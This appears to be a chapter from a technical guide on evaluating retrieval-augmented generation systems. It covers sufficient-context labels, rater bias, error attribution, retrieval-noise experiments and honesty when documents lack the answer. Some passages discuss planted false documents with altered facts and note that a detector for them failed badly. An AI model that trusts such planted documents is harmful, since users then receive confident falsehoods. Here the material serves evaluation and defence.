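To calculate w₁ and w₀, an evaluator must examine the documents as well as the answers, to determine whether the retrieved context was sufficient for each question. It is best to label the documents first, because a rater who knows that an answer was wrong may judge its documents more harshly.

### What to record for each question

Software can log part of the record automatically. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) recommends saving the versions of the corpus, the model and the model's instructions, along with each passage's rank, score and origin. The other entries need a person's or an LLM's judgment.

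| Record | How to get it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Passages and their order, as the model received them | Log them after reranking and shortening | Counting a passage that never reached the model |
| Whether they suffice | Human or automatic rater | Confusing a bluff with a misreading |
| Whether they mislead or conflict | Comparison with a trusted answer | Blaming the model for a false document |
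| Whether they are harmful | Safety judge tested on documents | Not knowing where unsafe text came from |
| Date and source | Log | Mistaking an outdated document for a model error |

A retrieved page can be sufficient to answer a question and still mislead the model, so sufficiency and accuracy need separate labels. For example, the United States has required food packaging to declare nine allergens since it added sesame in 2023. A page from 2022 that lists eight would be sufficient to answer a question about the number, but the answer would be wrong.

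Automatic checks for false documents can fail badly. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) tried to detect documents with one altered fact by using a model that judges whether one text follows from another. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.18, while guessing would score 0.5. The model tended to accept a near-copy because most of its words matched the original.

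### Why recall@k is not enough

Recall@k counts relevant passages, but a relevant passage may not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage on the causes of 404 errors is highly relevant, but it doesn't contain the answer, CERN.

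Recall also averages over passages, but a question may need several at once. Suppose two questions each need two passages. One retriever finds one passage for each question, and another finds both passages for the first question and none for the second. Both have a recall of 50%, but the first retriever supplies enough context for neither question, while the second does for one.

Searching the context for the answer's wording is not a reliable way to measure retrieval quality. An experiment in *Signed but Steerable* cut each context to its three best sentences. The answer's wording survived in 96% of the shortened contexts, but correct answers fell from 75% to 44%. Nearly all of the lost correct answers became abstentions, which rose from 13% to 43%. An evaluator who relied on the wording would conclude that the model had become too cautious, although the cut may have removed the sentences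 that showed what the answer referred to.

Even a passage that reaches the model may have little influence on the answer. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) measured each document's influence by giving the model different subsets of the documents and comparing the probabilities of the words in its answer. Depending on the retriever, model and dataset, the model largely ignored the top-ranked document for 16% to 77.5% of queries.

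### A definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) proposed the definition that much later work uses. A question Q and context C have sufficient context if and only if there is an answer A′ that is plausible given C. A rater can apply this definition without knowing the correct answer, and A′ doesn't need to be true. The faulty article that names Richard Dormer as the actor who played Thoros is therefore sufficient context, so the record needs a separate entry for misleading documents.

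The definition allows the model to combine facts in up to four steps, but not to fill gaps. If the only fact in the context is that Bob's mother was born in New York, the context isn't sufficient to determine where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient with the added facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas, but it is sufficient when combined with the fact that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

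### Rating sufficiency automatically

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-context pairs, deliberately including difficult ones, and tested several automatic raters against these labels. The best was Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with one worked example and instructions to break the question into steps and work through them before giving a verdict. It agreed with the human labels 93.0% of the time, compared with 87.0% without the example. A check for whether the reference answer appeared in the text agreed 80.9% of the time.

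The published precision and recall imply that Gemini correctly labelled about 58 of 62 sufficient contexts and 49 of 53 insufficient ones. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 87% to 96%. Joren and colleagues also used a cheaper rater, FLAMe, but the prompt printed in their appendix swaps the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient". This may be only a misprint, but anyone who copies the prompt should correct it.

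Evaluators also need to test a rater on their own documents. *Signed but Steerable* compared ways of detecting unanswerable questions, and the best method on one dataset was the worst on another. A question-answering model trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.70 on MS MARCO, while a reranker trained on MS MARCO had 0.63 on SQuAD and 0.83 on MS MARCO.

### What models did with and without sufficient context

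Joren and colleagues first report results using the human labels, as percentages of questions:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
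| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

Claude and GPT-4o resemble models B and A, respectively, in the invented example. Claude gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o with sufficient context and more without it. According to the mixture formula, Claude would have the lower overall error rate if the retriever found sufficient context for more than about 69% of questions, and GPT-4o would otherwise. The counts are too small to establish this about the two models, since Claude's 3.2% represents two questions.

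The study then used Gemini to label three larger sets of questions. Context was sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, which tests time-sensitive facts, and for about 44% each in HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions also require several facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient and insufficient context.

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
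| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

When the context was sufficient, the models usually gave more wrong answers than abstentions. Both became more common when it was insufficient, and the balance between them varied by model. The models still answered many questions correctly without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models had already learned the answers in training. In other cases, the question had only two possible answers, the context supplied a missing fact that the model could combine with what it had learned, or the rating was mistaken.

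Rashtchian and Juan, who co-wrote the study, report that the share of questions Gemma answered incorrectly rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context. Selection bias may account for part of the increase, because the second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, and these may be harder.

These 2024 models are now old. The closest newer test is *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which improves on the earlier design rather than repeating it. It uses each question twice, once with sufficient context and once with a key fact in that context replaced, removed or blurred. Across 3,344 such pairs, the averaged results show that 34 of 39 open-weight model configurations (the paper's text says 35) answered when the context was insufficient more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. Gemma 4 31B answered 23.0%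 of questions when the context was insufficient and abstained on 7.5% when it was sufficient. Qwen3.6 27B answered 27.9% of questions with insufficient context when its reasoning mode was off and 56.6% when it was on.

These error rates include correct answers given from memory, which Zhang and colleagues count as errors when the context is insufficient. The rates also exclude the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which may behave differently. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on 25.9% of questions despite having enough information, the highest rate among the models tested.

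### Using the label to decide when to answer

Models sometimes answer correctly even when their context is insufficient, so a system that refused to answer in all such cases would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. They fitted a logistic regression that uses these two signals to predict whether an answer will be wrong, and the system abstains when the predicted risk is above a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and usually raises the accuracy of the remaining answers.

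Adding the label increased accuracy on answered questions, compared with using confidence alone, by more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest thresholds and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. It didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the label had no weight in the regression. An evaluator who tests a system with such a filter should record the model's answer before the filter acts. Otherwise the model gets credit for the filter's abstentions.

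### How labelling errors bias the estimated bluffing rate

A rater that is right 93% of the time can still give a very misleading estimate of w₀, the wrong-answer rate with insufficient context. Let t be the share of insufficient contexts that the rater labels correctly, and f the share of sufficient contexts that it wrongly labels insufficient. If the rater's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the estimated rate is

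$$\hat w_0=\frac{(1-s)\,t\,w_0+s\,f\,w_1}{(1-s)\,t+s\,f}$$

The Gemini rater's results give t = 49/53 ≈ 0.925 and f = 4/62 ≈ 0.065. Applied to the two invented models, they produce these estimates:

| Model | True w₀ | Estimate, weak retriever | Estimate, strong retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| B | 40% | 37.7% | 19.5% |

With the strong retriever, 50 of 1,000 contexts are insufficient. The rater correctly labels 46 of them but also mislabels 61 of the 950 sufficient contexts as insufficient. More than half of the contexts labelled insufficient are therefore sufficient, and B rarely gives wrong answers in those cases. As a result, B appears to bluff half as often with the strong retriever, although its behaviour is the same. Retrieval quality therefore still confounds the measurement that was meant to control for it.

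One remedy is to check by hand only the contexts the rater labels insufficient, which here means 107 instead of 1,000. This would remove the 61 false alarms but still miss four insufficient contexts. The formula may also misjudge the bias if the rater and the model make errors on the same documents. If the model often fails on the sufficient contexts that the rater mislabels, the estimate could even be too high.

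### Assigning a wrong answer to a component

Darapaneni and colleagues describe an assistant that tells an insurance officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater when it doesn't. Either the exclusion clause never reached the model, or it did and the model contradicted it. Their rule distinguishes these cases by scoring the answer's faithfulness and the context recall, which measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed. Low context recall means a retrieval failure regardless of faithfulness, while adequate recall with low faithfulness means a generation failure. If both scores are adequate, a person checks whether the reference answer or the judge is wrong.

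In a simulation of 600 wrong answers with planted causes, the rule assigned 306 to retrieval and 260 to generation, left 34 undetermined, and agreed with the planted cause 91% of the time. This shows that the rule works if the scores are reasonably accurate. In a real system, the scores come from a judge model, whose mistakes could lower the agreement.

For evaluating honesty, the rule has a more basic problem. If the clause is missing and the model makes up an answer, the rule blames retrieval alone. An engineer deciding what to repair first may find that useful, but someone judging the model also needs to know that it bluffed. It is better to give the documents and the model separate verdicts:

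| Context | Answer | Documents | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient and true | Wrong | No fault | Misread or ignored them |
| Sufficient and true | Abstention | No fault | Abstained unnecessarily |
| Sufficient but false | Wrong but faithful | False document | No fault without reason to doubt it |
| Insufficient | Wrong | Information missing | Bluffed or misremembered |
| Insufficient | Abstention | Information missing | Abstained appropriately |

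Dividing errors more finely can help locate a fault in the documents. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 types of error in four stages: three in chunking (splitting documents into passages), three in retrieval, two in reranking and eight in generation. In one chunking error, a split removed the sentence describing a travel company's new platform as an online booking platform. The retriever found the rest of the passage, and the model answered that the documents didn't specify the platform. In a reranking error, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York were ranked highly, and the model concluded that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange.

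Leung and colleagues labelled 377 real errors by the earliest stage at fault and compared these labels with those of an automatic classifier. The two agreed in only 57.8% of cases. The classifier overcounted the model's errors. It assigned 122 errors to generation, compared with the human annotators' 93, and the annotators had traced 60 of those 122 to an earlier stage. If the three stages before generation are combined, the published counts give 76% agreement, which is still well below the simulation's 91%.

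Evaluators should also report error counts alongside percentages by stage, because the percentages alone can mislead. Leung and colleagues improved their chunking and passed more passages to the model, which reduced total errors from 832 to 534. The share that their classifier attributed to generation rose from 33% to 54%, but the number of generation errors hardly changed, from 272 to 288. The share rose mainly because other errors became rarer.

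All these methods need a threshold for adequate recall. *RAGExplorer* (2026) sets it at 70% of the required evidence because systems can often answer correctly from part of it, but a question may depend entirely on the missing 30%. Rerunning the failed question with oracle documents is a more direct check. If the answer is then correct, better retrieval could have prevented the error.

Diagnosis is harder when the system searches several times. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults at known steps of three-step searches and let the system continue from there. A method based on which evidence was missing attributed almost every failure to the first step, so it identified the faulty step in 91% of the failures that began there and in none that began at the second or third.

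### Contexts that are hard to label

Retrieved documents often answer only part of a question. Joren and colleagues label such contexts insufficient, but that label doesn't show whether the model used the part it had. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) scores each part of a three-part question separately. A student might ask whether a degree qualifies, what English score a course requires and whether a 70% average is enough, when the documents cover only the first two. Without an instruction to use only the documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. With the instruction, the rates were 0% and 6%.

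Scoring by part requires finer judgments, which depend on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own handling of the parts correct 54% of the time and Llama's 44%. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same responses, the scores were 30% and 32%, so the difference disappeared. The judges disagreed most about answers that slightly overstated the documents, such as those that turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a firm requirement.

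Evaluators can also add a borderline label, as in the audit of 200 contexts in Setiawan's *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026). They can then calculate w₀ twice, counting borderline cases first as sufficient and then as insufficient. If the comparison between two models changes, the result depends on the labelling rule.

A model may also know an answer that the documents lack. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, argue that sufficiency should therefore depend on the model. They give the model the same question and evidence several times and use the share of correct answers to measure sufficiency. This helps in deciding whether an assistant should answer or search again, but it is a poor basis for comparing models. The same documents could be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another, so the evaluator would be comparing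 them on different questions. A label based only on the documents avoids this, and the evaluator can record the closed-book result in a separate column.

Whether the model uses what it knows also depends on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was 83.7% accurate closed-book. When told to answer only from the context, it abstained in all 147 runs with off-topic passages. The model was following the instruction, so its abstentions aren't evidence of gaps in its knowledge.

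Conflicting documents need an explicit rule. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, contradictory context is insufficient unless it also contains a way to settle the contradiction, such as a date showing that one document replaced another. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) describes a stricter aim, in which any disagreement between scientific papers makes the evidence insufficient. It measures the disagreement as

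$$r=\frac{\min(N_{\text{support}},N_{\text{refute}})}{N_{\text{support}}+N_{\text{refute}}}$$

and labels the evidence insufficient if r reaches a threshold. One part of the paper sets the threshold at 0.5, which only an exact tie can reach. Five papers against four would give r ≈ 0.44 and count as settled, despite the stated aim.

Whether partial support counts as support may matter less. In a check of 100 examples, *ConflictScore* (2026) found that an automatic method for detecting conflicts was 92% accurate when partial support counted and 93% accurate when it didn't. Recording how many documents support each side, along with their dates and sources, lets another evaluator apply a different rule without rating the documents again.

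## Helpfulness when retrieved documents are noisy

After labelling the documents, an evaluator can measure how much worse the answers get as the documents get worse. Retrieval noise is irrelevant, misleading or false material in the retrieved context. Most experiments on it count correct answers to factual questions, which is only one part of helpfulness. The results also depend on how the experimenters made the noise, so two systems that both tolerate "66% noise" may have passed very different tests.

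### Ways to add noise

| Noise | What the experimenter does | Is the answer still in the context? |
|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Swaps some retrieved passages for unrelated ones | Often not |
| Random addition | Adds unrelated passages to the retrieved ones | Yes, if the retriever found it |
| Hard negatives | Adds or swaps in passages that look relevant but lack the answer | Depends on whether they are extra |
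| False documents | Changes the answer in a passage | Only if another passage has it |
| More documents | Raises k, the number of passages | More often than before |
| Changed order | Shuffles the passages | Yes |
| Reworded queries | Changes the question before the search | Often not |

Noise that removes the answer lowers s, the share of questions with sufficient context. An evaluation measures distraction only when the noise leaves the answer in place, because it then tests whether the model can still find the answer.

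Suppose an invented model is never distracted. It answers 80% of questions correctly when the answer is in its context and 30% from memory when it isn't. The retriever returns three passages, and for 70% of questions exactly one of them has the answer. The model's accuracy is then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. If an experimenter replaces two of the three passages at random, the answer survives for only a third of those questions, and accuracy falls to

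$$0.233\times 80\%+0.767\times 30\%\approx 42\%$$

If the experimenter instead adds six random passages to the original three, two thirds of the context is again noise, but the same model's accuracy stays at 65%.

### Early experiments

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jiawei Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could ignore irrelevant or false documents and decline to answer when the documents were unreliable. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu and colleagues, 2024) reported that adding random documents could raise accuracy, while highly ranked documents without the answer lowered it. Yoran and colleagues trained models on questions paired with irrelevant documents so that the models would learn to answer correctly anyway.

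Later work distinguishes more types of noise and requires more of the model. In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the skill of extracting an answer buried in noise from that of abstaining when there is no answer to extract. They argue that earlier training methods, including Yoran and colleagues', merged the two. In their tests on seven question-answering benchmarks, Yoran and colleagues' model averaged 56.1, compared with 60.1 for an ordinary model with retrieval and 64.2 for PA-RAG, a newer training method. But the published version of Yoran and colleagues' model that they used is built on Llama 2, while the PA-RAG model is built on Llama 3, so the gap between these two models reflects the underlying models as well as the training.

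### Replacing passages at random

Muthyam systematically tested random replacement in June 2026, using 500 SQuAD questions, a corpus of 20,958 paragraphs, an embedding retriever and FLAN-T5-base. Of the 56 runs, 32 had no added noise and covered every combination of four passage lengths, four values of k, and a reranker switched on or off. Another 12 added noise to four of these setups by giving each retrieved passage a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being swapped for a random one. The last 12 repeated some setups at 20% noise with different random draws.

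The table gives averages for both experiments. The last column shows the exact matches divided by the share of questions whose answer appeared in the context, a rough measure of how well the model used the answers it received.

| Condition | Answer in context | Exact match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise, k = 2 | 69.9% | 45.5% | 0.65 |
| No noise, k = 3 | 74.9% | 48.1% | 0.64 |
| No noise, k = 4 | 77.8% | 40.8% | 0.52 |
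| No noise, k = 5 | 79.6% | 36.7% | 0.46 |
| 10% replaced | 67.2% | 42.1% | 0.63 |
| 20% replaced | 60.4% | 37.3% | 0.62 |
| 30% replaced | 54.1% | 33.9% | 0.63 |

As noise rose from 10% to 30%, exact matches fell by 8.2 points and F1 fell from 54.8 to 44.2, but the ratio barely changed. The missing answers are enough to explain the drop in exact matches, and there is no sign that the random passages distracted the model from the answers that remained. Muthyam describes the result as progressive degradation under corrupted retrieval, which is accurate for the system but reveals little about how well the model copes with noise.

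Raising k, the number of retrieved passages, had the opposite effect. The answer reached the model more often, but the model used it less well. Results for individual setups suggest that the 512-token input limit was the cause, rather than confusion from the extra text. With 120-token passages, going from three passages to five raised the share of questions with the answer in the context from 76.6% to 81.8%, but exact matches fell from 49.6% to 19.6%. With 140-token passages, exact matches rose from 26.0% at k = 4 to 45.4% at k = 5. A fifth passage should not have helped that much if more text simply confused the model. The prompt placed the question after the passages, so truncation may have removed part of the question in some runs.

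Retrieving extra passages also gives some protection against replacement. If the retriever found g passages from the right source and each has a probability p of being replaced, the chance of losing all of them is p^g. At 20% noise, that is 20% for one passage and 4% for two. In Muthyam's runs at 20% noise with 80-token passages, a passage from the right source remained for 69.2% of questions at k = 5 and 56.6% at k = 2. The exact-match rates were 39.4% and 32.4%, respectively.

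Single runs of this kind can mislead, however. The k = 2 setup scored 32.4% in the noise experiment, but three repeat runs with the same settings averaged 35.7%, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Either the first noise sample was unusual or something else differed between the runs. Evaluators should sample the noise several times and report the spread in scores.

The best number of documents varied across other experiments. Ke and colleagues found that scores on programming problems usually peaked at three documents, even though their models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are far larger than FLAN-T5-base. When Anand and colleagues raised k on HotpotQA, scores with BM25 kept improving, while scores with better retrievers soon levelled off. A weak retriever is more likely to rank the useful passage low, so it gains more from a larger k. Comparing retrievers at a single k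 can therefore favour one of them.

### Rewording the question

Users also cause retrieval errors by misspelling words or phrasing questions awkwardly. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* measured the effect on 12 systems, each pairing one of four retrievers with one of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and the biomedical dataset BioASQ. GPT-4o rewrote each question to make it more formal, add redundant information or make it ambiguous, and software added typing errors to 10% or 25% of the words. Each type of change produced five versions of every question. One ambiguous version of "when does the cannes film festival take place" was "When might the Cannes Film Festival be held?"

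The table shows recall@5, in percent, for BM25 and an embedding retriever called BGE.

| Wording | Natural Questions: BGE | Natural Questions: BM25 | BioASQ: BGE | BioASQ: BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6 | 35.9 | 36.1 | 45.2 |
| Formal | 61.7 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 37.9 |
| Redundant | 55.1 | 23.6 | 33.0 | 25.0 |
| Ambiguous | 51.6 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 33.4 |
| Typos, 10% of words | 50.0 | 25.9 | 30.4 | 35.9 |
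| Typos, 25% of words | 34.4 | 17.1 | 27.8 | 29.9 |

A question's wording can change which retriever looks better. On BioASQ, BM25 led by nine points with the original questions and trailed by eight with the redundant ones, probably because BM25 also matches on the extra words. An evaluator who tests only tidy questions could choose the wrong retriever for users who write rambling ones.

The study then examined whether the retriever or the model was responsible for changes in the system's answers. For each reworded question, the researchers calculated the change in recall@5 and the change in whether the system's response contained the reference answer. They also gave the model the reworded question with oracle documents, where only the wording could affect the result, and with no documents. They then correlated each component's changes with the system's. These are the correlations for BGE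 and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Change in wording | Natural Questions: retriever | Natural Questions: model with oracle documents | BioASQ: retriever | BioASQ: model with oracle documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Redundant | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typos, 10% of words | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typos, 25% of words | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

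On Natural Questions, changes in the system's performance followed the retriever's more closely than the model's for every type of rewording. On BioASQ, that was true only for typos. The other types of rewording seem to have affected how the model read the question, even when it had the right documents. Typos did much more harm closed-book than with oracle documents, so a closed-book robustness test can exaggerate how sensitive a model is to spelling in a system with good retrieval.

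None of these correlations is strong. The highest retriever correlation for any of the 12 systems was 0.47, so a linear relationship with recall accounts for at most 22% (0.47²) of the variation in a system's changes. The paper's conclusion that the retriever mostly determines performance on Natural Questions holds for the averages, which rise and fall together, but is much less reliable for individual questions. A system can lose the labelled passage and still answer correctly from memory or another passage, or keep the labelled passage and answer wrongly.

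The ambiguous questions need separate treatment. GPT-4o was instructed to make the text "unclear to answer", so some versions may no longer have the same correct answer. A lower score on those questions doesn't necessarily mean the system became less helpful, since a good assistant might reasonably ask what the user meant.

### Varying the retriever and the model separately

Anand and colleagues' grid, which an earlier section used for a single question about Belle Gold, covers three models and four benchmarks. These are the F1 scores on HotpotQA, with each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings:

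| Documents | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 29.8 | 36.8 |
| BM25 | 35.6 / 38.9 | 35.5 / 35.4 | 33.1 / 34.4 |
| Embeddings | 53.4 / 57.9 | 53.3 / 57.0 | 53.5 / 56.1 |
| Embeddings and reranker | 60.1 / 65.2 | 59.6 / 63.9 | 60.4 / 63.8 |
| The same, after splitting the question | 57.3 / 62.3 | 56.5 / 60.3 | 57.5 / 62.7 |

Replacing BM25 with embeddings and a reranker raised every model's score by at least 24 points. With the same documents and corresponding reasoning settings, the three models scored within 4.5 points of each other. More reasoning helped most when the documents were good. On MuSiQue, it raised GPT-OSS's exact matches from 7.1% to 7.6% with BM25 and from 19.5% to 22.8% with the reranker. On FRAMES, a harder benchmark, more reasoning with BM25 lowered GPT-OSS's F1 from 22.9 to 18.5.

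More surprisingly, BM25 made GPT-OSS's answers better than its answers with no documents on all four benchmarks, and made Gemma's worse on all four. On MuSiQue, Gemma's F1 was 18.8 with no documents and between 7.3 and 7.6 with BM25. The no-document scores aren't broken down by reasoning setting, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Still, if a developer tried BM25 with only one of these models, their conclusion about whether search helps or harms would depend on which one they picked.

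Ke and colleagues' study of software tasks also compared retrievers. On the APPS programming problems, the difficulty-weighted score for working programs was 15.2 with no documents, 25.8 with the weakest retriever, 38.0 with BM25 and 56.0 with oracle documents. Rewriting the query usually lowered scores. The original query scored 38.4, compared with 33.7 when DeepSeek-V3 expanded it and 22.0 when GPT-4o did. But expansion helped when the input was code with its meaningful names removed, raising the similarity of summaries to the reference from 74.5 to 80.4.

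Part of BM25's success may come from the corpus. For APPS, 84% of the retrieved documents came from a collection of programming-contest problems with solutions. Ke and colleagues removed documents containing exact copies of the test solutions, but a differently written solution to the same problem could have remained. Finding one helps a user, but it makes the retriever look more useful than it would be for a new problem.

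Anand and colleagues conclude that better retrieval usually helps more than extra reasoning. This conclusion, like Ke and colleagues' similar one about retrievers and models, depends on the options compared. BM25 and a reranking pipeline differ greatly in quality, while Anand and colleagues' three models are all fairly small and open-weight, with similar scores. Adding a much weaker model would make the choice of model look more important, and dropping BM25 would make the choice of retriever look less important. An evaluator should therefore compare the options available for the product and report the gain from each.

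### How the choice of noise shapes a claim of robustness

Three recent methods for coping with noise show how much the test matters.

Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, describe a system that uses a model to label each document as supportive, contextual or irrelevant, and searches again if the evidence falls short. They tested it by adding random documents to the five that the retriever returned until noise made up about 30%, 50% or 70% of the set (roughly two, five or twelve extra documents). F1 fell only slightly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. But the original five documents were still there, and a document on an unrelated subject is easy to label as irrelevant. The test therefore shows that the system can discard obviously irrelevant documents, but not what happens when the retriever misses the answer.

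Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) introduced *ReFilter*, a method that gives each token of the retrieved text a weight and feeds the weighted text into the model's internal calculations, so the passages don't have to appear in the prompt. To test it with noisy documents, they replaced retrieved content instead of adding to it, swapping 33% or 66% for text from medical Wikipedia articles for questions on general subjects. That would mean replacing one or two of the three passages they normally used. ReFilter's scores fell less than those of the other methods, and it was less sensitive than ordinary RAG to shuffling the passages.

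A small drop in score when medical text replaces the retrieved documents can mean that a method filters noise well or that it hardly uses the documents. On the ComplexWebQuestions benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B had an F1 of 50.1 with no documents, 46.6 with ordinary RAG and 50.3 with ReFilter. If good documents add only 0.2 points, replacing them can't take much away. On 2WikiMultihopQA, ReFilter raised the score from 32.2 to 39.2, so a small drop there would be better evidence of filtering. A robustness result is much easier to interpret alongside the gain from clean documents.

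Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used more realistic noise. A small model summarizes the documents, and Llama 3.1 8B answers from the summary. Kim trained the summarizer with and without added false documents. The test started with one passage containing the answer, then added either a hard negative that the retriever had ranked in its top five or a false document made by replacing the answer in a passage with a wrong name. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

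| Dataset and training | Answer passage only | With a hard negative | With a false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, trained with noise | 66.3 | 58.8 | 54.0 |
| PopQA, trained without | 64.4 | 58.6 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, trained with noise | 51.9 | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Natural Questions, trained without | 51.7 | 49.8 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA, trained with noise | 74.7 | 73.0 | 70.2 |
| TriviaQA, trained without | 74.9 | 71.9 | 68.8 |

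False documents did more harm than hard negatives in every row. The benefit of training the summarizer with noise depends on the measure. On PopQA, the summarizer trained with noise scored higher in all three conditions, but a false document lowered its score by 12.3 points, compared with 10.7 for the other summarizer. With either kind of noise, it led by one question out of 413. On TriviaQA, a false document lowered the score by 6.0 points without the training and 4.5 with it. These results are for a summarizer and a model together, so they don't establish how Llama would handle the same documents directly.

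### Whether random noise is realistic

Critics of random noise can argue that it tests a failure that hardly ever happens, since a good retriever rarely returns documents on an unrelated subject. Muthyam lists the absence of similar-looking distractors as a limitation.

The results above give this objection some support. Random passages did not seem to distract even FLAN-T5-base, while Kim's system lost 7.5 points on PopQA when given one hard negative. Gemma did worse with real BM25 results than with no documents. These experiments used different models and questions, though, and none compared random passages with hard negatives while keeping everything else the same. The size of the difference also varies by dataset, since Kim's system lost less than two points from a hard negative on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

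Random noise is still useful because it is easy to generate and reproduce. A random passage also almost never contains the answer, whereas a hard negative sometimes contains it in words that the dataset's labels missed, which leads the experimenter to count a helpful document as noise. Random passages also isolate the effect of extra length. If accuracy falls when an evaluator adds them, the amount of text is a problem whatever its subject.

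The most realistic noise for predicting how helpful a product will be comes from the product's own retriever. An evaluator can collect the passages the retriever returned for questions it failed on, check that they lack the answer, and use them as hard negatives. Comparing these with randomly chosen passages of the same number and length shows how much of the loss of helpfulness comes from the hard negatives' content.

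### What a correct-answer score leaves out

No users rated the answers in these experiments, so the results don't show whether people would notice or care about the differences. Users may also value things that the scores don't measure, such as speed and links they can check. In Anand and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, the slowest combination of retrieval and reasoning took 5.9 seconds per question and the fastest took 0.1. Automatic measures of helpfulness can also conflict with each other. When Ke and colleagues added BM25 results to a code-repair task, the score for working programs rose from 64.0 to 76.5, but similarity to the reference repair fell from 66.3 to 46.4. A programmer who wanted a small edit might have preferred the version without retrieval, if it worked.

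Stable accuracy also does not establish honesty. A model can stay accurate under noise by ignoring the documents and answering from memory, which works for questions about famous people but fails for questions about a company's internal policies. Accuracy also does not distinguish bluffing from abstaining, as the earlier comparison of Apertus and Qwen showed. Training a model to answer correctly despite irrelevant documents could even encourage bluffing if the training data includes no questions on which it should abstain.

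If a false passage contradicts one that supports the reference answer, the most honest response may be to report the disagreement. Exact match counts that response as wrong but gives full credit to a model that picks the right name without mentioning the conflict.

These experiments measure safety even less directly. The questions were about trivia, science and programming, so a model that answers them well despite noise has not had to refuse anything. Being able to pick out one useful passage among many irrelevant ones would also help a model answer a harmful request if that passage contained dangerous instructions.

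## Honesty when the documents lack the answer or contradict it

An evaluator can test whether an assistant admits what it doesn't know by asking questions it can't answer and counting how often it abstains. The test also needs questions the assistant can answer, because without them an assistant that always abstained would get a perfect score. An assistant with retrieval can answer from the model's memory or from the documents, so the evaluator has to check both before deciding which questions the assistant should answer.

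### Four combinations of knowledge and documents

| | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | "What is the capital of Australia?" with an article on Canberra: answer | The same question with articles on Sydney's beaches: answer from memory, if the instructions allow it |
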